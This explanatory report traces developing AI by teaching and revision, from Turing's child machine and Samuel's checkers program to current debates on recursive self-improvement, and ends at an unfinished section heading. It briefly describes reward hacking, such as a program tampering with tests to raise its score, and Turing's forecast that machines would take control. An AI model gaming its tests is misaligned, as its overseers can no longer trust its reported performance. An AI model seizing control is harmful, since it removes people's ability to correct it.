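# Developing Machines by Teaching and Revising Them, and the Risk of Self-Improvement

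## What it means to develop a machine by teaching it

Programmers write most software by working out in advance what the computer should do and spelling it out, instruction by instruction. Engineers can also make a capable machine by starting with a simple one that can learn. They train it, see where it does badly, change its design or its training, and start over. Today's large AI models are made this way, and AI systems now do some of the work by writing code and running experiments for the next model. This raises the questions of whether machines that help build better machines could start a process that speeds itself up, and what could go wrong if they did.

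The classic description of the teaching method is in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), by the British mathematician Alan Turing. The paper is best known for the imitation game, a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and has to tell them apart. Its last section discusses how to build a machine that plays the game well.

### Turing's proposal

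Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer with storage for roughly a billion binary digits could play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of picking correctly. He thought engineers would manage the hardware and that the obstacle was programming. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". At that rate, sixty people working every day would produce about 1.1 billion digits in fifty years, close to the storage he had estimated. The plan was unworkable because every programmer throws work away, and Turing looked for a quicker method.

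Turing observed that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education, and experience other than education. He proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped that the mechanism was small enough to program easily. He called the result a *child machine*, a simple machine meant to become capable through teaching rather than complete programming. As a first approximation, he assumed that educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child, which is still much less than three thousand years of programmers' time.

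This splits the problem into a child program and an education. The two are closely connected, because the way to test a child program is to try educating it. Turing did not expect to find a good child program at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one machine and see how well it learned, then try another and see whether it did better or worse.

Turing compared this to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. The design and whatever the experimenter has understood about it carry over to the next attempt, but what a particular machine has learned does not.

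Turing gave two reasons to hope that the method would be faster than evolution. First, survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, because a slight improvement in an animal becomes apparent only over many lives and deaths, whereas an experimenter can compare two machines directly. Second, mutations in nature are random, but an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause "can probably think of the kind of mutation which will improve it". Suppose a machine loses its early lessons whenever it learns new ones. A random change would affect the memory only by luck, but an engineer who found that new entries were overwriting old ones would enlarge the memory.

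Turing was open that all of this was a hope. He began the section by admitting that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and he had little practical success to report. He had taught only a few things to one such machine, which he had worked out on paper in 1948. Both advantages over evolution also come from a person, who does the judging and the diagnosing. Most of the later argument about self-improving AI depends on how much of either a machine could do.

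### What rewards cannot carry and teachers cannot see

The simplest teaching method in Turing's paper uses rewards and punishments. The builder designs the machine so that events just before a punishment signal become less likely to recur, and events that led up to a reward become more likely to. Turing added that this does not assume the machine has feelings. Researchers now use the term *reinforcement learning* for training that makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

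Rewards and punishments carry very little information. Turing argued that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of these signals. Each signal settles at most one yes-or-no question, so *n* signals can distinguish at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> possibilities. Identifying one letter from an alphabet of 26 takes nearly five such answers on average, so a line of verse with forty letters would take almost 190 if every letter were equally likely, even for a pupil that wastes no guesses. Turing gave the example of a child who would end up very sore from learning "Casabianca", a poem for school recitation, by a game of Twenty Questions in which every "no" is a blow.

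Turing's remedy was to add "unemotional" channels. The teacher uses rewards and punishments to get the machine to obey orders in a symbolic language, then does most of the teaching in that language. Turing sketched how this might work in a machine that stores propositions and draws inferences from them. When the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine records that the teacher said so. It already holds the proposition that everything the teacher says is true, so it can derive the order itself, and its builder has designed it to act automatically on well-established orders. One sentence can thus teach what would otherwise take many punishments. Present-day *language models*, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks, likewise learn far more from text than from scores.

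The other limit is on how much the teacher knows about the machine. A person who programs an ordinary calculation tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He expected this to apply most strongly late in the education of a machine of well-tried design. This does not seem to have troubled him. Earlier in the paper he had deliberately allowed for working machines whose builders cannot properly describe how they operate. Proudfoot, in *Child machines*, a philosopher's account of this side of Turing's work, also quotes his suggestion that the teacher should be somebody "forbidden any detailed knowledge" of the workings.

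The experimenter was supposed to beat evolution partly by tracing weaknesses to their causes, which is hard when the machine's inner workings are obscure. The paper does not comment on this tension. The experimenter can still work backwards from behaviour by trying different lessons and seeing what changes. But the less anyone understands the machine's inner workings, the more each alteration is a guess, and the more the method relies on selection alone.

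The teacher's ignorance also makes it harder to notice when a machine has learned the wrong behaviour. Turing described learning as a search for behaviour "which will satisfy the teacher (or some other criterion)", but behaviour that satisfies a teacher may not be what the teacher wanted. For example, a program that earns points whenever its code passes a set of tests could tamper with the tests to earn them, and a teacher who can see only the score would have no way to notice. Earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend is usually called *reward hacking*.

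### The development cycle

Together, Turing's instructions describe a loop in which someone teaches the system, tests it, diagnoses its weaknesses, and changes its design or training. One pass through this loop is a *development cycle*.

Teaching a language model means training it, often by *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an already trained model on selected examples or feedback. In testing, an *evaluator* judges the system's output. The evaluator can be a person, a suite of automatic tests, or another model. Diagnosis means finding the probable cause of a bad result, such as faulty examples or a badly chosen reward. The change that follows may be to the training or to the *scaffold*, the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, points out that people can inspect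 and edit a scaffold from outside, and that the AI system running inside it can edit it too.

AI companies describe their own work in much the same way. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, plays down sudden inspiration and describes the usual routine as "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again". *Research acceleration* (2026), from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lists more steps: researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge the model, build the infrastructure to test the idea at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge what works into a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole loop. This matters for automation because making one step a hundred times faster does not speed up the others.

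"Better" has no meaning without an evaluator. Chen and colleagues define a self-improving system as one that takes part in producing a better version of itself or of its outputs, where some evaluator determines what counts as better. They trace the characteristic failures of these systems to their dependence on the evaluator. If the evaluator is wrong, the scores keep rising while the system gets better at the wrong thing.

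### Three claims behind one phrase

People who speak of AI that improves itself may mean only that a program gets better with practice. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, said that programs have been refining their own performance in response to feedback for decades. This report uses *self-improvement* more narrowly to mean a change made by an AI system that raises its own capability or that of its successor. The system then takes over some of the work of Turing's experimenter as well as the pupil's. Even in this narrower sense, the term combines three claims that need separate evidence.

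The weakest claim is that AI assists research on AI, which hardly anybody disputes. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Los Angeles Times). This alone implies little about acceleration. If an assistant saves every researcher a tenth of the working week, and its successors save the same tenth, research becomes somewhat faster and then stays at that speed.

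A stronger claim is that each improvement also makes the system better at producing the next one. This is called *recursive self-improvement* (RSI). *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits this sense of the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, who distinguished a growing capacity to improve from gains at a task. A model that gets better at recognising birdsong, for example, has improved but is no more useful to an AI laboratory. Turing hoped for something similar within a single machine pupil. Proudfoot quotes him on a "snowball effect", in which the more a machine has learned, the more easily it learns the next lesson.

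How far such a process goes depends on its *feedback strength*, which is how much further improvement one unit of improvement causes. If the strength stays at 0.5, a gain of 1 brings a further gain of 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, and the total never passes 2. If it stays at 1.2, the gains are 1, 1.2, 1.44 and so on, and the tenth round after the first brings about six times the original gain. Improvement helps to cause further improvement in both cases, but the gains grow from round to round only when the strength is above 1.

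The strongest claim is that the process can sustain itself without people, which would require AI systems to choose the research problems, do the work, judge the results and start the next round themselves. There is no public example of this. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, report that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Similarly, in nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed, an automatic signal scores the changes, but people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. Both findings cover only what laboratories choose to publish, and laboratories are least likely to publish their most advanced work.

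This last claim combines two questions that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats separately: whether AI could do the research as well as people at the same cost, and whether progress would then accelerate. The paper uses the term *self-sustaining acceleration* for cases where AI systems are enough to speed up progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. Progress could slow down even after a laboratory replaced all its researchers with AI, because good ideas get harder to find, and it could speed up year after year at a laboratory that kept the same number of people. The statistician I. J. Good's term *intelligence explosion*, for a rapid rise in machine ability caused by machines designing better machines, tends to blur the two questions because it suggests that the rise must follow once machines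 can do the designing.

### Why definitions of recursive self-improvement differ

Companies and researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for different degrees of AI involvement in improving AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, some leading companies apply it to any feedback from AI that goes into improving models, while others apply it only to AI that does the work fully autonomously. Anthropic uses the narrower sense, defining RSI as an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. OpenAI describes what its agents do now as "progress toward RSI" and uses "full RSI" for a state that it does not yet know how to reach safely.

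These definitions can classify the same system differently. Suppose an AI system rewrites the memory routine in its own scaffold, keeps the new version because it scores higher on a fixed set of programming problems, and then uses that version to look for the next edit. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines this as recursive self-improvement (RSI), because the system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the change and uses the revised system for further improvement. Anthropic's definition excludes it, because people trained the underlying model and there is no successor. Chen and colleagues would call this "bounded self-refinement", because the standard for judging improvement is fixed and lies outside the system. They would reserve open-ended RSI for a system that also rewrites that standard.

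That last possibility also came up when the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) asked Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, for a layperson's definition. He described asking an AI to create a better AI, "a child, by analogy", and then asking the child to create a child of its own. By "child" he meant a successor, not an untaught pupil as Turing did. Zittrain added that each new system might also be asked to refine what "better" means, in which case the descendants a few generations on might differ a great deal from the first. He took this as a sign of how hard it is to start such a process at all.

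Some researchers prefer a scale to a yes-or-no definition. Live Science describes a five-level scale proposed by a group in China. At the lowest level, people lead the development. At higher levels, the systems find their own weaknesses and decide how to address them, and eventually they improve their own method of improvement. In Turing's terms, the machine first takes over the diagnosis and then starts to redesign the experimenter's method.

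The choice of words affects policy. In *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity supports laws to keep people in practical control of AI development, but fears that alarm about uncontrollable RSI will lead to rules against any use of AI to improve AI, a long-standing practice in the field. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that AI improving itself without people would be nothing new, because RSI in the sense of AI assisting research has been going on for years.

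## The first attempts to teach machines, 1948 to 1963

When Turing proposed the child machine in 1950, he had already taught one on paper and found it difficult. Over the next thirteen years, other researchers taught a shopping program, a checkers player and a set of matchboxes. All of these machines learned things their designers had not built into them. The designers also made many of the improvements themselves, and most of the reports are detailed enough to distinguish these from what the machines learned.

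### Turing's P-type machine

Turing described his machine in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory in London. He had no computer to run it on, so he followed the machine's rules himself with pencil, paper and eraser. The report did not appear in print until 1968.

Turing's *P-type machine* is always in one of a fixed number of situations. For each situation, a table states what the machine does and has a space for a control symbol, 0 or 1, which determines the next situation. Most of these spaces are blank at the start, and teaching the machine means filling them in.

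Each entry in the table is uncertain, tentative or definite. When the machine reaches a situation whose entry is uncertain, it picks 0 or 1 at random, enters the digit tentatively and acts on it. The teacher watches and can send a pain or pleasure signal at any time. Pain makes every tentative entry uncertain again, and pleasure makes every tentative entry definite.

Turing's example has five situations. From situation *s*, the symbol 0 leads to the remainder of 2*s* on division by 5, and the symbol 1 leads to the remainder of 2*s* + 1. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, give a simplified version with two possible actions, A and B. If a remainder of 0 stands for situation 5, the possible moves are these:

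| Situation | Action | Next situation after 0 | Next situation after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | B | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | B | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | A | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | B | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the machine is in situation 3, where the entry is uncertain. It performs action B, picks 0 at random and moves to situation 1. There it performs action A, finds another uncertain entry, picks 1 and returns to situation 3. Both entries are now filled in, so the machine makes no more random choices and alternates between situations 3 and 1 indefinitely. The teacher cannot see the table, only the repeated actions B, A, B, A.

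Turing's machine fell into this loop, and he broke it with a pain signal, which erased both tentative digits and made the machine choose again. It had one chance in four of picking the same pair, in which case the teacher would repeat the punishment. A pleasure signal would have made the loop permanent, because both entries would have become definite and no signal can undo a definite entry. The signals also cannot single out particular entries, so pain erases every tentative one, including good ones that had nothing to do with the mistake.

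Turing then tried something much more ambitious, which was to train a P-type machine to become a *universal machine*. Such a machine, an idea from his 1936 work, can carry out any computation that another computing machine can, provided its memory holds the right instructions. He thought that training a P-type machine without external memory to do this was probably possible but not easy. He therefore gave a larger one a tape that it could move along and write 0 or 1 on, and he succeeded in training it to become a universal machine.

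Turing first had to find out what was inside the machine. Part of his method, according to Proudfoot, was to let it run under continuous pain. Constant pain cancels every tentative entry, so the machine keeps choosing at random and its behaviour gradually reveals where each choice can lead. Turing reconstructed the hidden table from this behaviour and worked out which digit each row needed. Then he steered the machine entry by entry, with pleasure for right choices and pain for wrong ones, until it had the table he wanted.

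This proved that two signals are enough to turn a largely blank machine into a universal one. Turing found it "perhaps a little disappointing" as a form of teaching. The intelligence came from the trainer, who had to know the finished table before he could reward the machine's random guesses that matched it. A schoolteacher, by contrast, does not need to know what a lesson changes in a child's brain. Turing objected that the procedure was too unlike the way a child is really taught, and he later remarked that the machine had "learnt so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching".

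Turing wanted to automate the teacher. Once electronic computers were available, he planned to program one to simulate a learning machine and to follow definite "teaching policies" in training it. He would let the whole system run for some time and then break in as "a kind of 'inspector of schools'" to see what progress it had made. The program would give the lessons, but a person would still write the policies and inspect the results. Turing never carried out the plan. When he wrote, the only working electronic computer that stored its own program was a tiny prototype at Manchester, and by the time he had a larger machine, his interest had moved to biological growth.

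Copeland and Proudfoot argue that later training methods succeeded mainly because they raise or lower numerical weights by small amounts, so a system can approach the right behaviour gradually. Turing seems not to have considered this. In the neural networks he described in the same report, training switches a connection fully on or off, and an entry in the P-type's table is likewise either 0 or 1.

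Electronic versions of the P-type came half a century later. In *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines*, Rouly reports trials with simulated mice that had to find food by smell in an enclosure with four feeding stations, only one of which was active at a time. In a control group of 255 mice that could smell but not learn, none survived. Most of the 255 mice with P-type controllers also died, but three lived for about 20,000 movements, against a group average of 2,870, and Rouly had to stop them because he ran out of time. Their tables showed that they had learned to stay near the food and not explore. The mice found this policy themselves, but Rouly had given them a library of possible movements and had defined pleasure as a reduction in hunger. The fact that only three of the 255 succeeded suggests that the method depends heavily on lucky early choices.

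### Oettinger's shopping programme

In 1951, Anthony Oettinger wrote the first learning program to run on an electronic computer, the EDSAC at the University of Cambridge. Proudfoot counts his programs as the earliest working AI programs that learned. Oettinger called this one a child machine, and it imitated a small child sent on a shopping tour of a simulated town. It learned which goods each shop stocked, so when it later had to fetch one of them, it could go straight to the right shop instead of searching by blind trial and error.

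If the program visited three shops in its first search for sugar and noted what each one sold, it might later need only one visit to find soap. It learned facts about the town, but Oettinger had written its methods for searching and remembering and its test of success. Nothing that Proudfoot describes would make the program quicker in a town it had never visited.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM took on a much harder task, getting a program to learn checkers (draughts). He worked on it in his spare time, finished his first learning version in 1955, showed it on television in February 1956 and published a long account in 1959. He refused to give the program standard openings or other expert knowledge of how to play, because he wanted to study learning and not just produce a strong player.

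The program looks a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. The score is a weighted sum of features of the board, and each feature's coefficient determines how much it counts. The program then works backwards from these positions, assuming the opponent will always make the reply that is worst for the program, and plays the move with the best resulting score. It cannot search to the end of the game, because a complete exploration would involve about 10<sup>40</sup> choices of move.

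Samuel tried two ways of learning. In *rote learning*, the program saves positions from its games together with their scores. If it always looks three moves ahead, each saved score reflects three moves of search. When a saved position turns up at the end of a later search, that search in effect reaches six moves ahead, and the program can save the deeper score too.

Several early attempts failed because nothing in the checkers program's scoring favoured finishing the game. With two kings against one, nearly every move preserves the win, so all those moves received the same score. Samuel then reduced the size of a score slightly for each move ahead that the scored position lay. After this change, the program took the shortest route to a win and the longest route to a loss.

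With about 53,000 saved positions, Samuel's checkers program played a very good opening and recognised most won and lost endings many moves in advance. Its middle game hardly improved, because too few of the saved positions came up again. Samuel estimated that the program would need at least twenty times as many positions, and he rated it as a better-than-average novice but "definitely not" an expert.

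The other method, which he called learning by generalization, changes the scoring itself. The program plays against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusts its coefficients after every move, while Beta keeps the same ones for a whole game. If Alpha wins, Beta copies Alpha's scoring. If Alpha loses, it gets a black mark, and after about three black marks the program sets Alpha's largest coefficient to zero to make it try a different way of scoring. Alpha uses 16 terms at a time from a list of 38. When a term proves of little use, the program moves it to the back of the queue of unused terms and brings in another.

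Suppose, for example, that Alpha scores a position at 2. On its next turn, it looks ahead and scores the new position at 6. The first score was probably too low, so Alpha gives more weight to the terms that raised it and less to those that lowered it. If the second score is lower than the first, Alpha makes the opposite correction. Over many moves, its scores come closer to those a deeper search would give.

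Samuel acknowledged a logical difficulty with this method, which is that the program uses its scoring to correct that same scoring. He answered that the quality of the scoring matters less the further ahead the program looks, so the later score is usually more accurate. But earlier and later scores can agree without the program playing well. Samuel pointed out in a footnote that the program could settle on terms that never change, such as the number of squares on the board, in which case its scores would agree perfectly but have nothing to do with winning.

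He prevented this by fixing one term himself, the piece advantage, which compares the numbers of pieces on the two sides. The program could not alter this term, and nothing else tied its scores to the real game. He wrote that if he had reversed the term's sign, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to lose one's pieces. In both cases the learning procedure would work properly but produce the wrong result, which is the pattern of reward hacking.

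In a first series of 28 self-play games, Alpha started with arbitrary terms of equal weight and won 16 games to Beta's 12. Play was extremely poor in the first seven games. Fairly good amateurs who played the program during games 15 to 21 called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was approaching the level of "a better-than-average player". Yet Alpha lost five of the last seven games. Beta had been receiving Alpha's improvements, so self-play results are a poor measure of absolute strength, and Samuel needed human opponents to see that the program was getting better.

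The program learned quickly but erratically, and it could not determine why. Samuel studied the games, identified several causes and made four main changes.

| Fault | Change made by hand |
|---|---|
| Bad play by the opponent misled the program about its own scoring | Correct only selected terms when a position turns out better than expected |
| New terms came in too often and became dominant on little evidence | Introduce one every 32 moves instead of every 8 |
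| Spectacular moves got the credit that belonged to the quiet moves before them | Compare scores over a longer stretch of moves when the difference is small |
| A lucky win could pass bad scoring on to Beta | Let Beta copy Alpha only after Alpha has won a majority of games |

Samuel also used the results of the first series to choose the starting terms for the next. In the new series Alpha won 18 of the first 28 games, lost 4 and drew 6, and the learning was much steadier. He warned that the two sets of figures were not strictly comparable, because Beta now copied Alpha less often. This was partly by design and partly the result of a programming error that had disabled the copying for some of the tests.

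After 13 or 14 games, the program corrected many terms that had started with the wrong sign, which had made it count advantages as drawbacks. It developed a good middle game, which rote learning had not achieved. Its openings stayed weak and unconventional, and after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one when the lone king held a double corner. The terms came from Samuel, who had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own.

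Samuel's main claim was that a program could learn, in eight to ten hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote it. The claim later led to a dispute with the mathematician Norbert Wiener. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012) confirms that the program began beating its author quite early, though experienced players noticed that it had no sustained strategy. Beating the author is a low standard compared with the best human play. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel reported great improvement but conceded that the program still could not outplay checkers masters. Much of that improvement came from his own redesign of the program, including a new kind of scoring table and better ways to skip unpromising lines of play.

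### Michie's matchboxes

The British computer scientist Donald Michie built a learning machine that needed no computer. MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine, plays noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and always moves first. Michie's *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning Part I* (1963) gives the number of boxes as 287, one for each position the opening player can face when rotations and reflections count as the same. Chalkdust's *Menace* puts the number at 304.

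Each box contains coloured beads, and each colour stands for a move. To find the machine's move, the operator takes the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forward. The colour of the first bead to reach the front gives the move. After a win, the operator rewards every move the machine made by adding three beads of the chosen colour to each box used. After a draw the operator adds one bead to each, and after a defeat the operator punishes the moves by removing the chosen bead from each box.

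The box for the opening move starts with four beads each for corner, side and centre, so the chance of a corner opening is 4 in 12, or 33 per cent. If the machine opens in the corner and wins, the box then holds seven corner beads out of 15, and the chance rises to 47 per cent. If it opens there and loses, the box holds three out of 11, and the chance falls to 27 per cent.

Boxes for later moves start with fewer beads, down to one of each colour for the machine's fourth move. In a box with three possible moves at that stage, a win raises the chance of the chosen move from 33 to 67 per cent, and a defeat removes it for good. Michie chose this design because a move near the end is more likely to be responsible for the result, so its probability should change more. Samuel faced the same problem of dividing credit, which Turing's pain signal did not account for.

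MENACE learned which moves to prefer in the positions it met. Michie had worked out the list of positions, the legal moves, the bead counts and the rewards beforehand. Because each box learned separately, what MENACE learned in one position did not change its play in similar ones. This worked for 287 positions, but it would not work for checkers, where a program with 53,000 saved positions still played the middle game poorly.

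With help from a programmer at Ferranti, Michie also simulated the machine on a Pegasus 2 computer, which played about a game a second. The program multiplied or divided the odds of a move instead of adding or removing beads. When both sides played at random, the opening player won about twice as often as the other. When both sides learned, they played at a near-expert level after a few hundred games.

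The machine learned less well against a random opponent, and neither of two runs led to faultless play. Michie thought the rewards and punishments were almost certainly too strong, so that the machine "jumped to premature conclusions" and never entirely got rid of them. A random opponent also leads the game into far more positions than an expert with fixed habits does. A machine can therefore learn quickly from a predictable opponent without learning to play the positions that opponent avoids.

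Michie next changed how the program valued results. A fixed reward for a draw makes sense for a beginner but not for a player that usually wins. The revised program valued each result against the average of recent results, so a draw earned a reward after a run of defeats and a punishment after a run of victories. The program kept track of the average, but Michie, not the program, recognized that the old standard had become too easy.

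Michie had first heard of the child machine from Turing, in wartime conversations at Bletchley Park, and he applied the idea to robotics. As Proudfoot recounts, his laboratory in Edinburgh built the Freddy robots, which learned to handle objects and to assemble a toy from blocks of different shapes. In the 1990s the roboticist Rodney Brooks and his colleagues built Cog, a robot with a head, arms, cameras and microphones, and many people helped teach it to reach for objects and play with toys. Diego-san, a later toddler-like robot, learned to reach for things and move them to its mouth. The P-type machine had little influence on this work, because hardly anyone knew of the 1948 report.

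### What small games can and cannot show

Samuel chose checkers because it has a definite goal, definite rules, at least one reliable sign of progress along the way, and a body of existing knowledge against which to test the learner, not because the game was important. He noted that many economically important problems have no definite rules. Mistakes in games also do little harm. A machine can lose hundreds of times and use up only some beads or computer time, whereas a machine learning to treat patients could harm them with its mistakes.

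The experiments showed that, under these favourable conditions, a machine can acquire a skill that its designer neither programmed nor has, with an automatic judge in place of a teacher. This had been in doubt. They do not show that the same is possible where success is a matter of opinion or where the learner can influence the judge. A checkers program cannot influence whether a game is recorded as a win, but even there Samuel had to guard against scores that agreed with each other and meant nothing.

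Strong play is also weak evidence of learning, because showing that a system has learned requires comparing the same system before and after. Chinook, a later checkers program from the University of Alberta, reached world-champion level in the early 1990s. According to American Scientist, its strength came entirely from memory and fast calculation. It searched at least 19 moves deep and had a database of every position with eight or fewer pieces. In 2007 its makers proved that perfect play from both sides leads to a draw.

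Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning 2*, says programs of this kind were commonly known as "hill-climbing". A hill-climber makes small changes that raise its score and can get stuck on a low hill even when a higher one is nearby. Samuel's program had a modest form of feedback, since better scoring made the look-ahead more accurate and so improved the next correction. He still expected progress to get harder, and by 1959 he believed his tests had reached diminishing returns. To go further, the program needed new terms or a better learning rule. Playing better checkers did not make it better at inventing either, so Samuel had to do that work himself.

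## Early arguments that taught machines could outrun their teachers

Samuel's checkers program learned to beat him, but it depended on him for new ideas about how to learn. Between 1950 and 1965, Turing, Good and Wiener each argued that machines might surpass their teachers. They had very little evidence from working machines, so they argued mostly from analogies and definitions. Some steps in their arguments are much weaker than others.

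### Turing's atomic pile

Ada Lovelace, writing in the 1840s about a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed, objected that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. In his 1950 paper, Turing restated this as the claim that a person can put an idea into a machine, and the machine will respond for a while and then fall silent, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He then offered another comparison, to an atomic pile (an early name for a nuclear reactor). A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile.

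Turing thought that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one further idea. He thought a smallish proportion are "supercritical", meaning that a single idea may lead them to a whole theory. Animal minds seemed to him clearly subcritical. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

The dividing line is a feedback strength of 1, but a machine below it could still be very productive. If each idea leads on average to 0.9 others, one idea produces a total of ten, including the original, and at 0.99 it produces a hundred. Counting the machine's ideas for a while might not be enough to tell whether its feedback strength was above or below 1.

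The comparison shows that a machine could, without contradiction, produce more than anyone put into it, but it gives no reason to expect such a machine. It also does not describe recursive self-improvement, because the thousandth neutron in a pile is no better at splitting atoms than the first. Similarly, a supercritical mind has more and more ideas, but the ideas need not be good, and the mind need not get better at having them. Turing described this analogy and a second one as "recitations tending to produce belief", and wrote that only building and testing the machines would really settle the matter.

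### The schoolmaster and the machines that talk to each other

A year or so later, Turing went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme from Manchester. He argued that a machine able to learn from experience could start out simple and become elaborate, and that well-chosen experiences would speed this up. He also saw that a builder who knew the mechanism could cheat by picking experiences that force the machine into a structure planned in advance, which is hardly better than hiding a person inside it. Turing had come close to this himself when he trained the P-type machine.

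He therefore wanted the machine to be taught by a competent schoolmaster who knew nothing about how it worked. The mechanic who had built it could repair it or return it to an earlier state, but could not teach it. If the machine then became capable, nobody could say that the teacher had written the answers into it.

The drawback is that the schoolmaster can judge the machine only by its behaviour. In the 1950 paper, Turing described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried. A teacher could likewise approve of every answer a much larger machine had given and still not know how it would behave in a new situation.

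Turing argued for this part of the talk step by step. For the rest, he assumed for the sake of argument that such machines were possible and considered what would follow. He thought they would probably soon outstrip human powers, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He therefore said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

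Machines might keep improving because they do not die and can practise on each other, but neither reason is conclusive. A machine that lasts forever can still stop learning, and two machines in conversation can confirm each other's mistakes. Turing asserted that greater ability would lead to control but gave no argument for it. Chess programs now play better than any human without controlling anything. To take control, machines would also need the means to act in the world, and either aims that led them to take it or people who handed decisions over to them.

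Later work supports the idea that machines can learn by practising on each other, at least in games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program built by DeepMind, an AI company in London. It started with the rules of Go and no human games. After playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to nil. The rules of Go determined who won each game, but machines that only talk to each other have no equivalent way to judge the result.

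### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Good had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park during the war. In a December 1958 lecture at IBM, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he imagined a machine costing perhaps $100 million that could design a better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would clearly occur at that point, and that people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and would no longer need to work.

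Good returned to the idea in 1962 and again in 1965, when he used the phrase "intelligence explosion". Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the version that later writers usually cite. Together, his papers amount to this argument:

1. People can build a machine with about the intelligence of a human being.
2. At a moderate extra cost, they can build an *ultraintelligent machine*, one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
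3. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
4. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
5. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on.
6. There would then be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

Good made the claim about cost in reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would produce an ultraintelligent one. He gave no calculation. His reasons are clearer in his 1962 paper, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, where he supposed that engineers had built a machine with the latent intelligence of a small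 lizard. He thought they could probably match a human baby's at many times the expense, and the baby Newton's for a small percentage more. The last step is somewhat plausible, because Newton was born with a brain much like other people's, but it does not follow that going beyond Newton would add as little to the expense.

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine supports one round of improvement but does not guarantee more. Such a machine far surpasses people at design, so even if it is the best machine people can design, it should be able to design a better one. Later rounds depend on how much better each new machine is at design and how much harder the next design is.

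The first machine in Good's process was essentially a child machine, though he did not call it that. In 1962 he expected its training to resemble a baby's, with demonstrations, rewards and punishments first and conversation later. Its teachers would then explain to it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. In 1965 he added that it would need ordinary language so that the instructor could teach it rapidly, and so that it could later teach the instructor, taking over the work of Turing's experimenter.

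Good already had terms for this change in 1959. He defined learning as modifying a procedure in the light of experience so that it tends to improve. The method of modifying the procedure is itself a procedure, which he called "type II", and improving it is type II learning. There can be higher types too. Michie did the type II learning himself when he changed how his noughts-and-crosses program valued a draw, whereas Good's intelligence explosion requires machines to do it.

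### Does design get harder faster than designers get better?

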